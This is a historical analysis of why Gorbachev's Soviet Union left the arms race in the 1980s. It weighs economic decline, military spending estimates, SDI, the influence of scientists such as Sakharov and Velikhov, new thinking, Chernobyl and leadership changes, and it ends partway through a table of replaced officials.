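The economy grew in 1986 because of a good harvest. That year's small balance-of-payments surplus suggests that cheap oil did not cause an immediate foreign payments crisis. The budget deteriorated faster, partly because of Gorbachev's policy of "acceleration", a failed attempt to speed up growth that relied heavily on the defence industry. Cheap oil made his position worse, but it cannot explain the disarmament plan of January 1986, which the General Staff had drafted before most of the fall in prices.

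### What the military cost

Nobody knows exactly how much of its output the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces. The main estimates for the 1980s are:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, for 1980 | About 15 percent of gross national product | The agency's own reconstruction of military costs |
| Clifford Gaddy, an American economist | About 20 percent | Share of the workforce in the defence sector |
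| Yegor Ligachev, a Politburo member | 18 percent of national income | His recollection |
| Soviet government, for 1989 | 77.3 billion roubles, or between 8 and 9 percent of gross national product | The first full defence budget it published |

Prices account for much of the disagreement between the estimates. The state set the prices of both tanks and the steel in them, so a rouble spent on weapons could use more labour and material than a rouble spent elsewhere. Counting workers avoids this problem but treats a missile engineer as equal to a clerk. The estimates also express military spending as a share of different totals. Ligachev's percentage is a share of Soviet "national income", which left out most services, so it is higher than it would be as a share of gross national product.

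Even the lowest of these figures was high for a country at peace, and the military took a larger share still of scarce skilled labor. Gorbachev later wrote that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research and development. The Soviet Union also had to support its allies. A Central Committee estimate from the start of the 1980s put foreign aid alone at 2 percent of output.

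Soviet leaders had tried to contain these costs before 1985. Snyder (1988) notes that purchases of strategic weapons levelled off from the mid-1970s, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders on the need to control spending. The military's share of output still rose in the early 1980s, which can happen when the economy slows more than military spending does. If military spending starts at 15 percent of output and grows 3 percent a year while output grows 2 percent, its share reaches about 16.5 percent after ten years.

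Gorbachev at first made the problem worse. He wrote an increase in military spending into the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 and supported further increases until 1988. In January 1989 he announced that the military budget would fall by 14.2 percent and arms production by 19.5 percent over the next two years. American intelligence agencies estimated that real military spending fell by 4 to 5 percent in 1989.

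If the military took between 15 and 20 percent of output, cutting its spending by 14.2 percent would free between 2.1 and 2.8 percent of output. This was a useful saving, but it was much smaller than the budget deficit, and it would help civilians only if arms factories could make something else. After Gorbachev's United Nations speech in December 1988, the Politburo considered publishing the true cost of defence. Gorbachev refused because he expected that people who learned how much the military consumed would think his reductions absurdly small.

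A simple economic explanation fits this chronology poorly, because Gorbachev approved a large programme to match SDI, offered deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik and signed the INF Treaty, all while his military budget was rising.

### Why change came when it did

Brooks and Wohlforth make the strongest case that economic decline drove Soviet policy, and they allow for this delay. They argue that the economy worsened suddenly in the mid-1970s, but that leaders needed several years of bad figures to be sure the slump was permanent. Politburo records show leaders repeatedly worrying about it from 1980 onwards. They tried familiar remedies first, because abandoning a decades-old foreign policy was politically and ideologically difficult. Gorbachev began with one such remedy, acceleration, and his proposals became more radical when it failed. Medvedev remembered that he and his colleagues saw the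 need for military cuts "only gradually, under the pressure of extremely acute economic problems".

Economic decline helps explain Soviet policy in 1988 and 1989, when the deficit was growing fast and Gorbachev turned to unilateral cuts. It is a less convincing explanation for the INF Treaty. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Marshal Akhromeyev did tell Shultz that his country was in trouble and added, "That is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF". Akhromeyev disliked parts of the treaty, so he had no obvious reason to make excuses for it, although he may have wanted to convince Shultz that the Soviet change was sincere. But when the Politburo decided in February 1987 to negotiate on missiles in Europe separately from SDI, the recorded arguments were about Reagan's remaining time in office and European opinion. Moscow may have wanted an agreement because of economic trouble,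 but it made that concession in February because of the political calendar.

Critics have focused on the years before Gorbachev. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (2014) recounts an objection by the historian Mark Kramer. Kramer argued that if Soviet leaders already saw a sharp decline in 1980, the economy cannot explain Gorbachev's reforms, because none of the three leaders before him would have considered them. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the earlier leaders had also begun to retreat, and cite their refusal to send troops into Poland in 1980 and 1981, when the Solidarity movement was threatening communist rule.

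Trachtenberg finds the Polish evidence even stronger than Brooks and Wohlforth do. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, Andropov said that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took control of Poland, and nobody contradicted him. One of his reasons was that he feared the West would respond to an invasion with heavy sanctions. Trachtenberg also dates the trouble earlier, arguing that Soviet leaders had known about their economic problem since the late 1960s. He notes that in Brooks and Wohlforth's own graph, American growth overtakes Soviet growth in about 1974.

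An earlier start to the economic pressure helps explain Soviet caution over Poland, but it makes the timing of the exit from the arms race harder to explain. The leaders who stayed out of Poland had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and were still deploying SS-20s. If economic pressure lasted nearly twenty years and was compatible with all these decisions, it cannot explain why the large concessions came between 1986 and 1988.

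### Why retreat and not mobilisation

A government that is falling behind can also concentrate its resources on catching up. The Soviet Union did this in the 1950s, when it matched American thermonuclear weapons and missiles at great cost. In the early 1980s senior officers wanted to do it again. General Makhmut Gareev, then a deputy chief of the General Staff, recalled a plan to build new research centres and assign the best scientists to microelectronics.

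Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why such a drive had become unattractive. The effort of the 1950s came when the economy was growing at its fastest, but by the 1980s there was little growth to pay for another. The military already took most of the research money. Technology had also become harder to develop alone. From the late 1970s, Western companies increasingly shared the cost and risk of research, bought parts from one another and spread their factories across several countries. By many estimates, more than 90 percent of the alliances they formed in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. Soviet industry had no access to this network, which was densest in fields with military uses, such as computers, aerospace and new materials.

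Catching up therefore seemed to require foreign partners. In 1987 the Soviet government legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it allowed foreigners to own a majority of a joint venture. Western governments restricted the technology that their companies could sell to the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders recognised that only a more moderate foreign policy would persuade them to relax the rules. Even conservatives with careers in the defence industry, such as the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, wanted more contact with Western companies.

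Nuclear weapons also made retreat less dangerous than it had been for earlier declining powers. Brooks and Wohlforth mention this only in a footnote, because nuclear deterrence did not change in the 1980s, but it deserves more weight. As long as the Soviet Union could retaliate, it could respond to economic decline by shrinking its army and withdrawing tanks from Germany without inviting an invasion.

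In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) criticises the argument for favouring material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and the reformers around him. He accepts that the Soviet Union was "modern history's most overextended empire" and that economic decline was necessary for reform, but denies it was sufficient. He thinks most of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through indefinitely. According to America's review, *Rethinking New Thinking*, English's earlier book traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to reformist intellectuals who had been developing their ideas since Stalin's death.

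English also argues that hardliners had an alternative, and cites the same General Gareev. Gareev and his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had wanted the Soviet Union to abandon its dependants in the third world, stay out of Afghanistan and stop copying every American weapon.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, went back to the interview and found that Gareev and Ogarkov also favoured a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and an end to building aircraft carriers. Brooks and Wohlforth consider this itself a programme of retrenchment, and a more ambitious one than Gorbachev carried out before 1988. They add that their claim was always that retreat was the most likely response to decline, not the only possible one. English never says how likely he thinks the alternatives were, and Brooks and Wohlforth give no number either.

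The two sides also read the testimony of Soviet conservatives differently. Dmitry Yazov, who became defence minister in 1987 and joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that there had been no alternative to retrenchment. English suspects that careerism explains Yazov's support, since Gorbachev had appointed him. Brooks and Wohlforth reply by citing the biography that English used, which says that Yazov ordered a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century and was especially impressed by the troop cuts that followed the Crimean War. This suggests that he took the economic argument seriously, but it doesn't show that he would have chosen Gorbachev's treaties.

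Gareev's plan is evidence for both sides. It supports Brooks and Wohlforth's view that people with very different politics saw the same economy and wanted to spend less on much of the military. But they define retrenchment so broadly that almost any large saving counts. Gareev wanted to cut what he considered waste so that the Soviet Union could compete better in the technology that mattered. As Brooks and Wohlforth describe it, his plan included the research drive in microelectronics and no agreement with the United States. A Soviet leader who adopted it would have saved money in some areas but stayed in the arms race.

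They reply that the plan was impractical because the military already took up 80 percent of spending on science. That is a good reason to think the research drive would have failed, but the Soviet government might still have tried it. Gorbachev had spent two years on acceleration, which also relied on the defence industry to rescue the economy.

### Whether SDI forced a surrender

Writers who credit SDI with ending the Cold War describe a deliberate economic attack. In their account, the United States opened a competition in a field where it was ahead, and the Soviet leadership, seeing that its economy could not sustain the race, sought concessions and finally accepted defeat. Podvig's examples of this view are Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) and "Gorby Didn't Fall, He Was Pushed", an article by the activist Grover Norquist. The Katayev papers make it possible to check most of these steps.

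If SDI was as frightening as these writers believe, it should have affected Soviet diplomacy early. Some accounts credit it with bringing Moscow back to the arms talks in November 1984, because Soviet negotiators insisted on discussing space weapons. But Podvig found that Moscow returned with essentially the same positions it had held in 1983. If its main aim had been to stop SDI, he reasons, it would have offered something in exchange on strategic or intermediate-range missiles. Instead, the United States made the concession on the agenda by agreeing to include space weapons. Soviet officials had also paid the programme little attention at first. Katayev's notes on the Military Industrial Commission's agenda for the third quarter of 1983 cover roughly 20 meetings, and Podvig could connect nothing on that agenda to SDI.

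The most expensive parts of the Soviet programme to match SDI were older projects, which needed no additional resources when they became part of the 1985 package. Podvig concludes that military spending was a heavy burden on the economy but that SDI did not add substantially to that burden.

Finally, the timing of officials' discussions suggests that cost did not drive the response to SDI. In the papers that Podvig used, the efficiency of military spending becomes a regular topic at meetings of the Central Committee's defence department in the second half of 1987. It becomes prominent, along with moving resources to civilian use, only in 1988. By then the leadership had already approved the cheaper countermeasures.

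In a shorter article on the thirtieth anniversary of Reagan's speech, Podvig (2013) goes further and overstates the case when he writes that the cost of the arms race was very far down the list of Soviet concerns at the time of Reykjavik. On 4 October 1986, a week before the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that a new round of the arms race would put unbelievable pressure on the economy and that the Soviet Union would lose "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Brooks and Wohlforth quote this record as evidence for their argument.

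The two findings are compatible if they concern different costs. Officials in the defence department were dealing with existing programmes, while Gorbachev was talking about a race that had not yet begun. He may well have feared what a full competition in space would cost. Expected costs can influence a government as well as current ones, so the small cost of the Soviet response does not by itself prove that SDI had no economic effect.

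But he could avoid that cost without surrendering, because the countermeasures of 1987 offered a cheaper response. Moscow then agreed to cut missiles without the limits on SDI that it had demanded. A government that still believed SDI could disarm it would have had good reason to keep its missiles. Moscow also continued its work on missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which suggests that it had not given up competing. Podvig found that SDI led to projects for missiles that could get through a defence, although some of its American advocates had expected it to convince Moscow that building more missiles was pointless.

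Podvig's evidence has limits. Katayev advised the Central Committee secretary responsible for the defence industry and kept the papers that passed through his office. An official in the finance ministry or the state planning committee might have left papers in which money comes up much earlier. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, Podvig judges the size of a programme mainly by whether it produced hardware or reached flight tests. This method is good at showing that the Soviet Union did not build a copy of SDI, but less good at measuring what the research cost, because scientists can spend years on a laser that never reaches flight tests.

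### American pressure and American reassurance

The Pershing II missiles are a better example of successful pressure than SDI. They were already deployed in West Germany, and Reagan was willing to trade them. Moscow probably would not have destroyed all its SS-20s if the United States had put nothing comparable in Europe.

Even so, pressure alone did not produce the result. It first led the Soviets to walk out of arms talks in 1983, and the exchange came only under a new leader. SDI was not useful in a bargain the way the Pershings had been, because it was mostly research and Reagan refused to trade it.

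Reagan's approach to Moscow also changed before Gorbachev took power. In January 1984 he gave a speech calling for a better working relationship with the Soviet Union. When Moscow proposed talks on banning space weapons in July, his administration accepted without preconditions but suggested including offensive weapons. Moscow rejected this format, Reagan repeated the offer at the United Nations in September, and the two governments agreed to hold talks in November. Reagan was therefore already negotiating when Gorbachev arrived, and American policy in these years combined pressure with diplomacy.

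Reagan reassured Soviet leaders mainly by being willing to meet and eventually to sign. He did not join the nuclear test moratorium, and he kept SDI. Yet talks could affect Soviet politics even without large American concessions. Podvig argues that the negotiations gave Soviet leaders an alternative to the defence industry's plans and drew political support away from new weapons, while SDI mostly helped those in Moscow who wanted the arms race to continue. The Soviet decision in July 1985 to approve a programme matching SDI supports his argument.

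Congress meanwhile made SDI less threatening. The administration had planned to spend about $26 billion on it between 1985 and 1989, but Congress cut every annual request. For 1986, Reagan asked for $3.7 billion and received about $2.75 billion. In December 1987, a few days before the Washington summit, a new defence law barred funding for tests that went beyond the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev was about to drop his demand for a separate laboratory limit and rely on the treaty. The law made that concession safer, whether or not he had the law in mind.

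The timing also weakens the claim that SDI coerced Moscow. SDI looked most promising in 1985 and 1986, when Moscow was trying to match it and refusing to cut missiles unless Washington limited it. Moscow dropped that condition between 1987 and 1989, as American spending on SDI levelled off at around $4 billion a year and the technical difficulties became clearer. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the programme's aim to stopping a limited attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme under its old name. The United States had spent about $30 billion on it without deploying a defence.

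### Which relief, and when

The order of Gorbachev's arms cuts suggests that saving money was not his main purpose at first. Most of the possible savings lay in an army, navy and air force of about five million people and in the factories that supplied them. Deployed missiles were cheap to keep by comparison, and destroying them under foreign inspection also cost money. Yet Gorbachev began with a halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and offered deep missile cuts in 1986. He did not announce large troop cuts until December 1988, or a smaller military budget until January 1989.

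Podvig argues that Gorbachev and his advisers worried mainly about the danger of a continuing nuclear build-up, which fits the order of events well. However, a leader who wanted savings might also have started with nuclear treaties, because better relations with the West would make it safer to shrink the army later. Brooks and Wohlforth describe a hope in Moscow that if the Soviet Union became less threatening, the coalition against it would weaken and it would need fewer forces. The order of the cuts is therefore evidence against a search for immediate savings, but it does not rule out a plan to save money later.

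Economic decline gave every Soviet leader of the 1980s a strong motive to seek relief from military spending, and by 1988 the state of the budget had made that need urgent. But a leader could have sought relief by quietly limiting growth in the military budget, as Brezhnev did, or by cutting the army to pay for better electronics, as Gareev wanted. Gorbachev instead chose treaties that required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States, and he began pursuing them while his weapons budget was still rising.

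## New thinking and the scientists who advised Gorbachev

Gorbachev defended unequal treaties with a doctrine he called new thinking. Its main propositions were:

- Security is mutual. A country does not become safer by frightening its rival, because the rival will build more weapons or be quicker to fire in a crisis.
- Nuclear war cannot serve politics, since it would destroy whatever the two sides were fighting over.
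- Interests that all people share, above all survival, outrank the interests of any class. Soviet doctrine had traditionally treated relations with the West as part of a struggle between classes.
- Armed forces need only be sufficient to deter or repel an attack. Gorbachev called this reasonable sufficiency. It allowed the Soviet Union to have fewer weapons than its rivals without considering itself in danger.

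Gorbachev presented much of this doctrine to the 27th Party Congress, which opened in February 1986. A leader who accepted it could sign a treaty that required him to give up more missiles than his rival, if the treaty left both countries safer. But politicians also adopt principles to justify what they already intend to do, so the doctrine's fit with Gorbachev's decisions does not prove that it caused them.

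### Where the ideas came from

Most of new thinking consisted of older ideas. The idea of mutual security owed much to an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which called it "common security" in its 1982 report. The commission argued that in the nuclear age a country could be secure only together with its adversary. Its members included Georgy Arbatov, the head of Moscow's institute for American studies, who later advised Gorbachev.

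As von Hippel recalls, Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev repeated those words in their joint statement at Geneva in 1985.

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made an early version of the claim about common human interests in a 1968 essay, which called for cooperation between East and West and for free debate. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) reports that more than 18 million reprints appeared within two years. The government barred Sakharov from weapons work and, in 1980, exiled him to the closed city of Gorky after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. It is hard to show that the essay influenced Gorbachev, but it is evidence that someone from inside the Soviet weapons programme could reach such conclusions more than a decade before the economic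 alarm of the early 1980s.

In conventional forces, reasonable sufficiency resembled what West European analysts called non-offensive defence. An army would keep the weapons needed to hold ground and give up those needed to invade, so that its neighbours had less to fear. The analysts developed the idea at workshops of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had discussed arms control since 1957. Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian at Arbatov's institute, took part and became a leading advocate of the idea in Moscow, as von Hippel writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013).

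In February 1987 the West Europeans put their case to Gorbachev's advisers at a scientists' forum in Moscow. Three of the West Europeans and von Hippel later accepted an invitation to explain it to Gorbachev in a letter. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel suggests these arguments probably helped provide the intellectual basis for the tank withdrawals of December 1988.

### How much is sufficient

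Reasonable sufficiency is hard to quantify. In a private conversation that February, von Hippel told Sakharov about a proposal to leave each superpower with 2,000 nuclear warheads, about a tenth of what the United States then deployed. He said the two countries could still annihilate each other, and Sakharov asked what that meant.

Von Hippel quotes the exchange in a talk, *A Discussion about Arms Control with Andrei D. Sakharov* (2000). Sakharov argued that the damage would depend on how the war began and on each side's defences, and that only an organisation like the General Staff had enough information to estimate it. He also doubted that anyone could decide in peacetime how much damage a government would accept in a war.

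Von Hippel had reason to distrust official estimates. In 1974 the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told a senator that a limited Soviet attack on American nuclear forces might kill between 15,000 and 25,000 people, but nobody had done the calculation. The Pentagon then estimated one million deaths, and the figure rose to 16 million after a panel of outside experts, including von Hippel, corrected the Pentagon's assumptions.

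Both men had a point, and their arguments together reveal a weakness in the doctrine. A political leader could declare that Soviet forces need only be sufficient, but if only the General Staff could work out what was sufficient, it would largely decide how far to cut. START allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads, three times von Hippel's figure, which also included tactical weapons.

### What Chernobyl added

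The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, three months after Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and two months after the party congress opened. New thinking had already begun, but the accident made the danger of radiation much easier to imagine. The government had to evacuate more than 100,000 people around a single reactor, in peacetime and with its hospitals and transport intact. In a television address on 14 May, Gorbachev said that a nuclear war would be far worse, and he renewed the moratorium on nuclear tests.

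On 3 July 1986, when the Politburo discussed the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had assured the leadership for thirty years that reactors were safe, and that ministries and institutes had escaped outside control. He could have said the same of the ministries that built weapons. The accident gave him a strong reason to look for other advice. Its effect on his negotiating position is less clear, because at Reykjavik in October he still refused to cut missiles without limits on SDI.

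### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Some of that other advice came from the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which Evgeny Velikhov founded in the spring of 1983, soon after Reagan's speech on missile defence. Velikhov also led a separate, official panel on beam weapons. His deputies on the committee were Kokoshin; Roald Sagdeev, a physicist who directed the Space Research Institute; and Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a popular science programme on television.

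The committee first wrote an open letter to American scientists, asking whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. In 1964, American scientists had argued to Soviet colleagues that a determined attacker could defeat such a defence and that building one would provoke the other side to add missiles. Two senior Soviet physicists helped persuade their government, which signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. Velikhov had since succeeded one of them as head of the Soviet fusion programme and the other as a vice president of the Academy of Sciences. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the discussion with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists could reach Washington through their American colleagues.

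Only the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired, replied directly. It had not changed its view, and it sent a delegation to Moscow in November 1983. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, taught the Soviet group about the weaknesses of the American proposals.

In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a working group that produced a report on space-based missile defence. Its title page and a press summary survive in the CIA's *Letter to John Holmfield (Sanitized)* (1985). The nine authors included the arms specialist A. G. Arbatov, and two retired generals advised them. The group considered a system of 18 laser stations, each with a range of about 5,000 km, in three polar orbits. It found that small missiles and lasers could disable the stations. This vulnerability made the system more destabilising because each side would have a reason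 to shoot first, one to save its stations and the other to get its missiles through. The report recommended an asymmetric response, which the authors thought would be more effective and much cheaper than a Soviet version of SDI.

The committee published its findings as a book in 1986, in Russian and English. The authors took their descriptions of SDI's weapons from American publications and used simple physics to estimate how to defeat them. Soviet citizens had never been able to read an open technical discussion of future weapons, according to von Hippel. Some wrote angry letters demanding that the government prosecute the scientists for revealing how the Soviet Union would defeat SDI.

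Von Hippel judged that the book had almost no direct effect on the American debate, but that the committee's work helped persuade Gorbachev to choose countermeasures. Velikhov had the access to make the case. He accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and afterwards became a close adviser, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026). In an interview that *Time* published in September 1985, Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy".

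But the leadership had approved the programme to match SDI eight weeks earlier. Drafts of the committee's report had been circulating in Moscow since 1983, and Podvig thinks the official panel had almost certainly reached very similar conclusions. The expert case against copying SDI was therefore available in time, and a scientist who had helped write it was advising the general secretary, but the leadership still approved the industry's plan. In his 2013 article, von Hippel describes the Soviet programmes as ones Gorbachev inherited and then phased out. This description leaves out the expansion that Gorbachev's government approved in July 1985.

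The industry had a detailed plan, while the scientists had a general argument for countermeasures. Their argument did not establish who should build what, or whether a smaller missile force would still be safe. It took a form the government could approve only in the programmes of 1987.

### Sakharov and the package

Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in Gorky in December 1986 to tell him he could return to Moscow. On 11 February 1987, three days before the scientists' forum opened, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Sakharov in his apartment, and the KGB recorded their conversation.

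Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and cut missiles. Sakharov had been thinking much the same, but he fairly described the official worry that a defence too weak to matter now might stop all the missiles left after deep cuts. Stone replied that American interest in SDI would decline once Reagan left office.

Sakharov answered the worry at greater length in his speeches to the forum, which he published in *Time* as *Of Arms and Reforms*. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He also rejected the common argument that a poor defence could still protect a country that struck first. He said that the victim's retaliation might not be very weak, and that most methods of getting through the defence would also work in a retaliatory attack.

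He argued that Moscow should drop linkage because missile cuts could then begin, SDI would lose popularity and Congress would probably prevent its deployment. He thought that if Moscow insisted on linkage, the arms race would continue and the United States would inevitably deploy SDI.

If the United States deployed SDI anyway, Moscow could halt its reductions, replace vulnerable silo missiles with mobile ones and prepare to attack the satellites. Sakharov estimated that this would cost about as much as continuing the arms race under the package. Dropping linkage would therefore leave the Soviet Union no worse off if SDI was deployed, and much better off in the likely case that it was not.

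The argument works only if Moscow would have time to react. Sakharov had some grounds for thinking it would. The United States would need several years to launch a network of armed stations, and the defence would rely on relatively few reconnaissance satellites that were easy to destroy. He probably exaggerated the danger of keeping the package, since Congress was already cutting SDI's budget.

Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of Sakharov's ideas during the forum. They may simply have been defending official policy in public, but their opposition fits poorly with any account in which Gorbachev's scientific advisers led him away from linkage. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but not his proposal to untie the package. Gorbachev heard about the proposal anyway, because von Hippel presented Sakharov's recommendations in a speech to him and a large audience at the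 Kremlin.

Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, also sent Gorbachev a partial transcript of the private conversation. The Russian government released it in 1992. Someone had underlined several passages, including von Hippel's statements that Soviet warheads were more powerful than American ones and that the Soviet Union was about five years behind in making them lighter for a given power. Sakharov's remark that the Soviet Union had a much larger share of its warheads on missiles in silos than the United States did was also underlined.

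In his 2000 talk, von Hippel assumed that Gorbachev had underlined the passages. By 2017 he said the KGB might have done it for Gorbachev's benefit. Either way, the passages he lists concern the nuclear balance and Sakharov's chances of travelling abroad, not linkage. They are better evidence that Gorbachev wanted basic facts from outside the bureaucracy than that Sakharov changed Gorbachev's mind about SDI. Von Hippel had seen a similar problem in the White House, where officials usually explained technical matters to the president while pressing him for a decision on them.

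Gorbachev partly credited the forum for the February decision on linkage. In his book *Perestroika*, published later that year, he wrote that the discussions had made a great impression on him and that he had reported on them to the Politburo, which then separated medium-range missiles in Europe from the rest of the package. He was writing partly for foreign readers and had reason to flatter them. The recorded Politburo discussion, however, focused on political timing and European opinion.

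Von Hippel goes too far when he writes that the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks after the forum. Sakharov wanted to separate all missile cuts from SDI, but the Politburo still tied cuts in strategic weapons to SDI. The forum may still have helped Gorbachev present the concession as a response to world opinion.

### Whether the ideas changed policy

Evangelista makes the most ambitious claim for the influence of such contacts in *Unarmed forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews. He concludes that foreign scientists and peace activists at times played a crucial part in Soviet policy by supplying information and ideas to a closed society. In his view, they encouraged moderate responses where the government might otherwise have chosen hard-line ones.

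Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that some of the ideas behind the new Soviet view of security originated among Western liberal internationalists, and that neither the balance of power nor domestic politics alone can explain the content of the change. He also argues that to affect policy, ideas need supporters with access to the people who decide. In a centralised state such as the Soviet Union, an idea could achieve little until it reached the top leaders, but it could then become policy quickly.

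Velikhov's career supports this. When Politburo members objected to the American seismic stations near the Soviet test site, he was able to tell Gorbachev that the Americans had already arrived. In 1987 he arranged for three American congressmen and two journalists to visit a secret radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down. But the events of July 1985 show that access to the leader was not enough, since the defence industry had it too.

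One objection is that leaders adopt ideas that suit their needs. Gorbachev needed better relations with the West and, increasingly, lower military spending, and new thinking supported both. Janice Gross Stein's *Political learning by doing* (1994) calls him an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner" in its subtitle. This fits both explanations, because a leader can look for new ideas for practical reasons and still learn something that changes what he does.

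One way to test the objection is to ask whether the ideas existed before the need became urgent:

| Idea | In circulation by | Soviet decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defences are easy to defeat and provoke more missiles | 1964 | ABM Treaty, 1972; countermeasures to SDI, 1987 |
| Security must be mutual | 1982 | Party congress, 1986 |
| Armies should give up the means of invasion | Mid-1980s | Tank withdrawals, announced in 1988 |
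| Missile cuts need not wait for limits on SDI | February 1987 | Intermediate-range missiles, February 1987; strategic weapons, 1989 |

The case against missile defence clearly came before the economic crisis, so the leadership did not invent it to justify saving money. The other ideas in the table date from years when Soviet leaders were already worried about the economy. But a leader may adopt even an old idea only when he finds it useful, so early origins show that these ideas were available to Gorbachev, not why he chose them.

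A better test is whether the ideas predict choices that economic need does not. The asymmetric response fails this test because the scientists recommended countermeasures partly because they were cheap, and a government that only wanted to save money would have made the same choice. The Krasnoyarsk visit is stronger evidence that the ideas mattered. Inviting American politicians to a secret site saved no money, and a government under pressure over the radar could have kept denying the charge or quietly dismantled the radar.

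In 1989 Velikhov also took Americans to a laser site at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon had presented as part of a Soviet missile defence. They found one 20-kilowatt laser and a group of smaller ones with a combined output of about 100 watts, at a time when the United States was testing a laser in the megawatt range. When American weapons experts later looked at the visitors' photographs, one exclaimed, "Toys!" The decision to let the visitors in suggests that the Soviet government was not relying on exaggerating its strength.

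The withdrawals from Eastern Europe also suggest that the ideas influenced Gorbachev. He could have saved money by demobilising soldiers anywhere, but he chose forces suited to an invasion, which is close to what the advocates of non-offensive defence had recommended. This match is not conclusive, because the army had its own reasons for wanting fewer tanks at the front, but those reasons do not easily explain why he also gave up the river-crossing units.

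Much of the testimony about the scientists' influence comes from the scientists themselves. Von Hippel took part in many of the events he describes, and Sagdeev co-wrote the 2026 account. They can reliably report whom they met and what they proposed, but they could not observe how much weight Gorbachev gave their advice.

The scientists also had some success before Gorbachev took office. Von Hippel writes that their discussions with American colleagues helped bring about Andropov's moratorium on anti-satellite tests, and that the draft treaty of the same month drew substantially on a model by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. But Andropov did not offer to destroy all the SS-20s or invite Americans to secret military sites. Both leaders could draw on the same scientists, so the scientists' advice alone cannot explain why Gorbachev went so much further.

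## Leadership change, control of the military and the price of reform

Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced much the same slowing economy as Gorbachev and, from March 1983, the same American plan for missile defence. But only Gorbachev, who succeeded Chernenko in March 1985, took the Soviet Union out of the arms race.

### What the succession can show

Economic problems and SDI both put pressure on Andropov and Chernenko, so neither alone can explain why policy changed after them. But the comparison is limited. SDI was little more than a speech for most of Andropov's term, and he held office for only fifteen months and Chernenko for thirteen, both of them ill for much of that time.

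It is fairer to compare Andropov with Gorbachev in his first fifteen months, which ended in June 1986. By then Gorbachev had approved the programme to match SDI, suspended nuclear tests and proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but he had not signed a treaty, dropped linkage or withdrawn any tanks from Eastern Europe. Andropov had also declared a moratorium, on anti-satellite tests. Gorbachev's proposals went further, and the CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) called his arms control offers inconceivable under his predecessors. But if he had died that summer, historians might remember him as another leader who proposed disarmament while continuing to arm.

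Gorbachev's predecessors had also tried to restrain the military. According to two of the CIA's sources, Andropov decided to give the Defence Council a civilian staff, so that officers would no longer control the assessment of foreign threats. He never did so, perhaps because he was ill or the military resisted. In April 1984 Chernenko publicly rejected calls for a longer working week and a special defence fund. That September the leadership removed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, who had been pressing for more money to answer the American build-up. Chernenko still promised to make no unilateral concessions.

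Gorbachev was also lucky in his timing. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, died in December 1984. He had spent his career in the arms industry and had strongly influenced the two previous successions. His replacement, the 74-year-old Sergei Sokolov, had no seat on the Politburo and so took no direct part in choosing Chernenko's successor. Andropov had already promoted younger officials, such as Ligachev and Ryzhkov, who supported Gorbachev's plans to modernise the economy. A healthy Andropov might have used the same opportunities, although nothing suggests he would have accepted unequal missile cuts.

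Grigory Romanov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, is the rival whose views are best known. The CIA's informants said that he courted officers and hardline politicians, and one claimed that he had promised to make Ogarkov defence minister. A government under Romanov would probably have been friendlier to the arms industry. But a contender's promises are weak evidence of what he would do in office, since Andropov had also courted the military before trying to reduce its influence. Gorbachev removed Romanov in July 1985, but the leadership approved the industry's plan to match SDI that same month, so the industry could evidently get what it wanted without him.

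### New people in the key posts

Gorbachev had never served in the armed forces and had few friends in the high command, and he began by lowering its standing. He reportedly kept senior officers out of Chernenko's funeral. He also made Sokolov, the defence minister, only a candidate member of the Politburo, who could speak but not vote. The two previous defence ministers had been full members.

He then replaced most of the people who made decisions about weapons and arms control:

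| Post | Previous holder | Replacement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign minister | Andrei Gromyko | Eduard Shevardnadze | July 1985 |
| Central Committee secretary for the defence industry | Grigory Romanov | Lev Zaikov | July 1985 |
| Commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Vladimir Tolubko | Yuri Maksimov | July 1985 |
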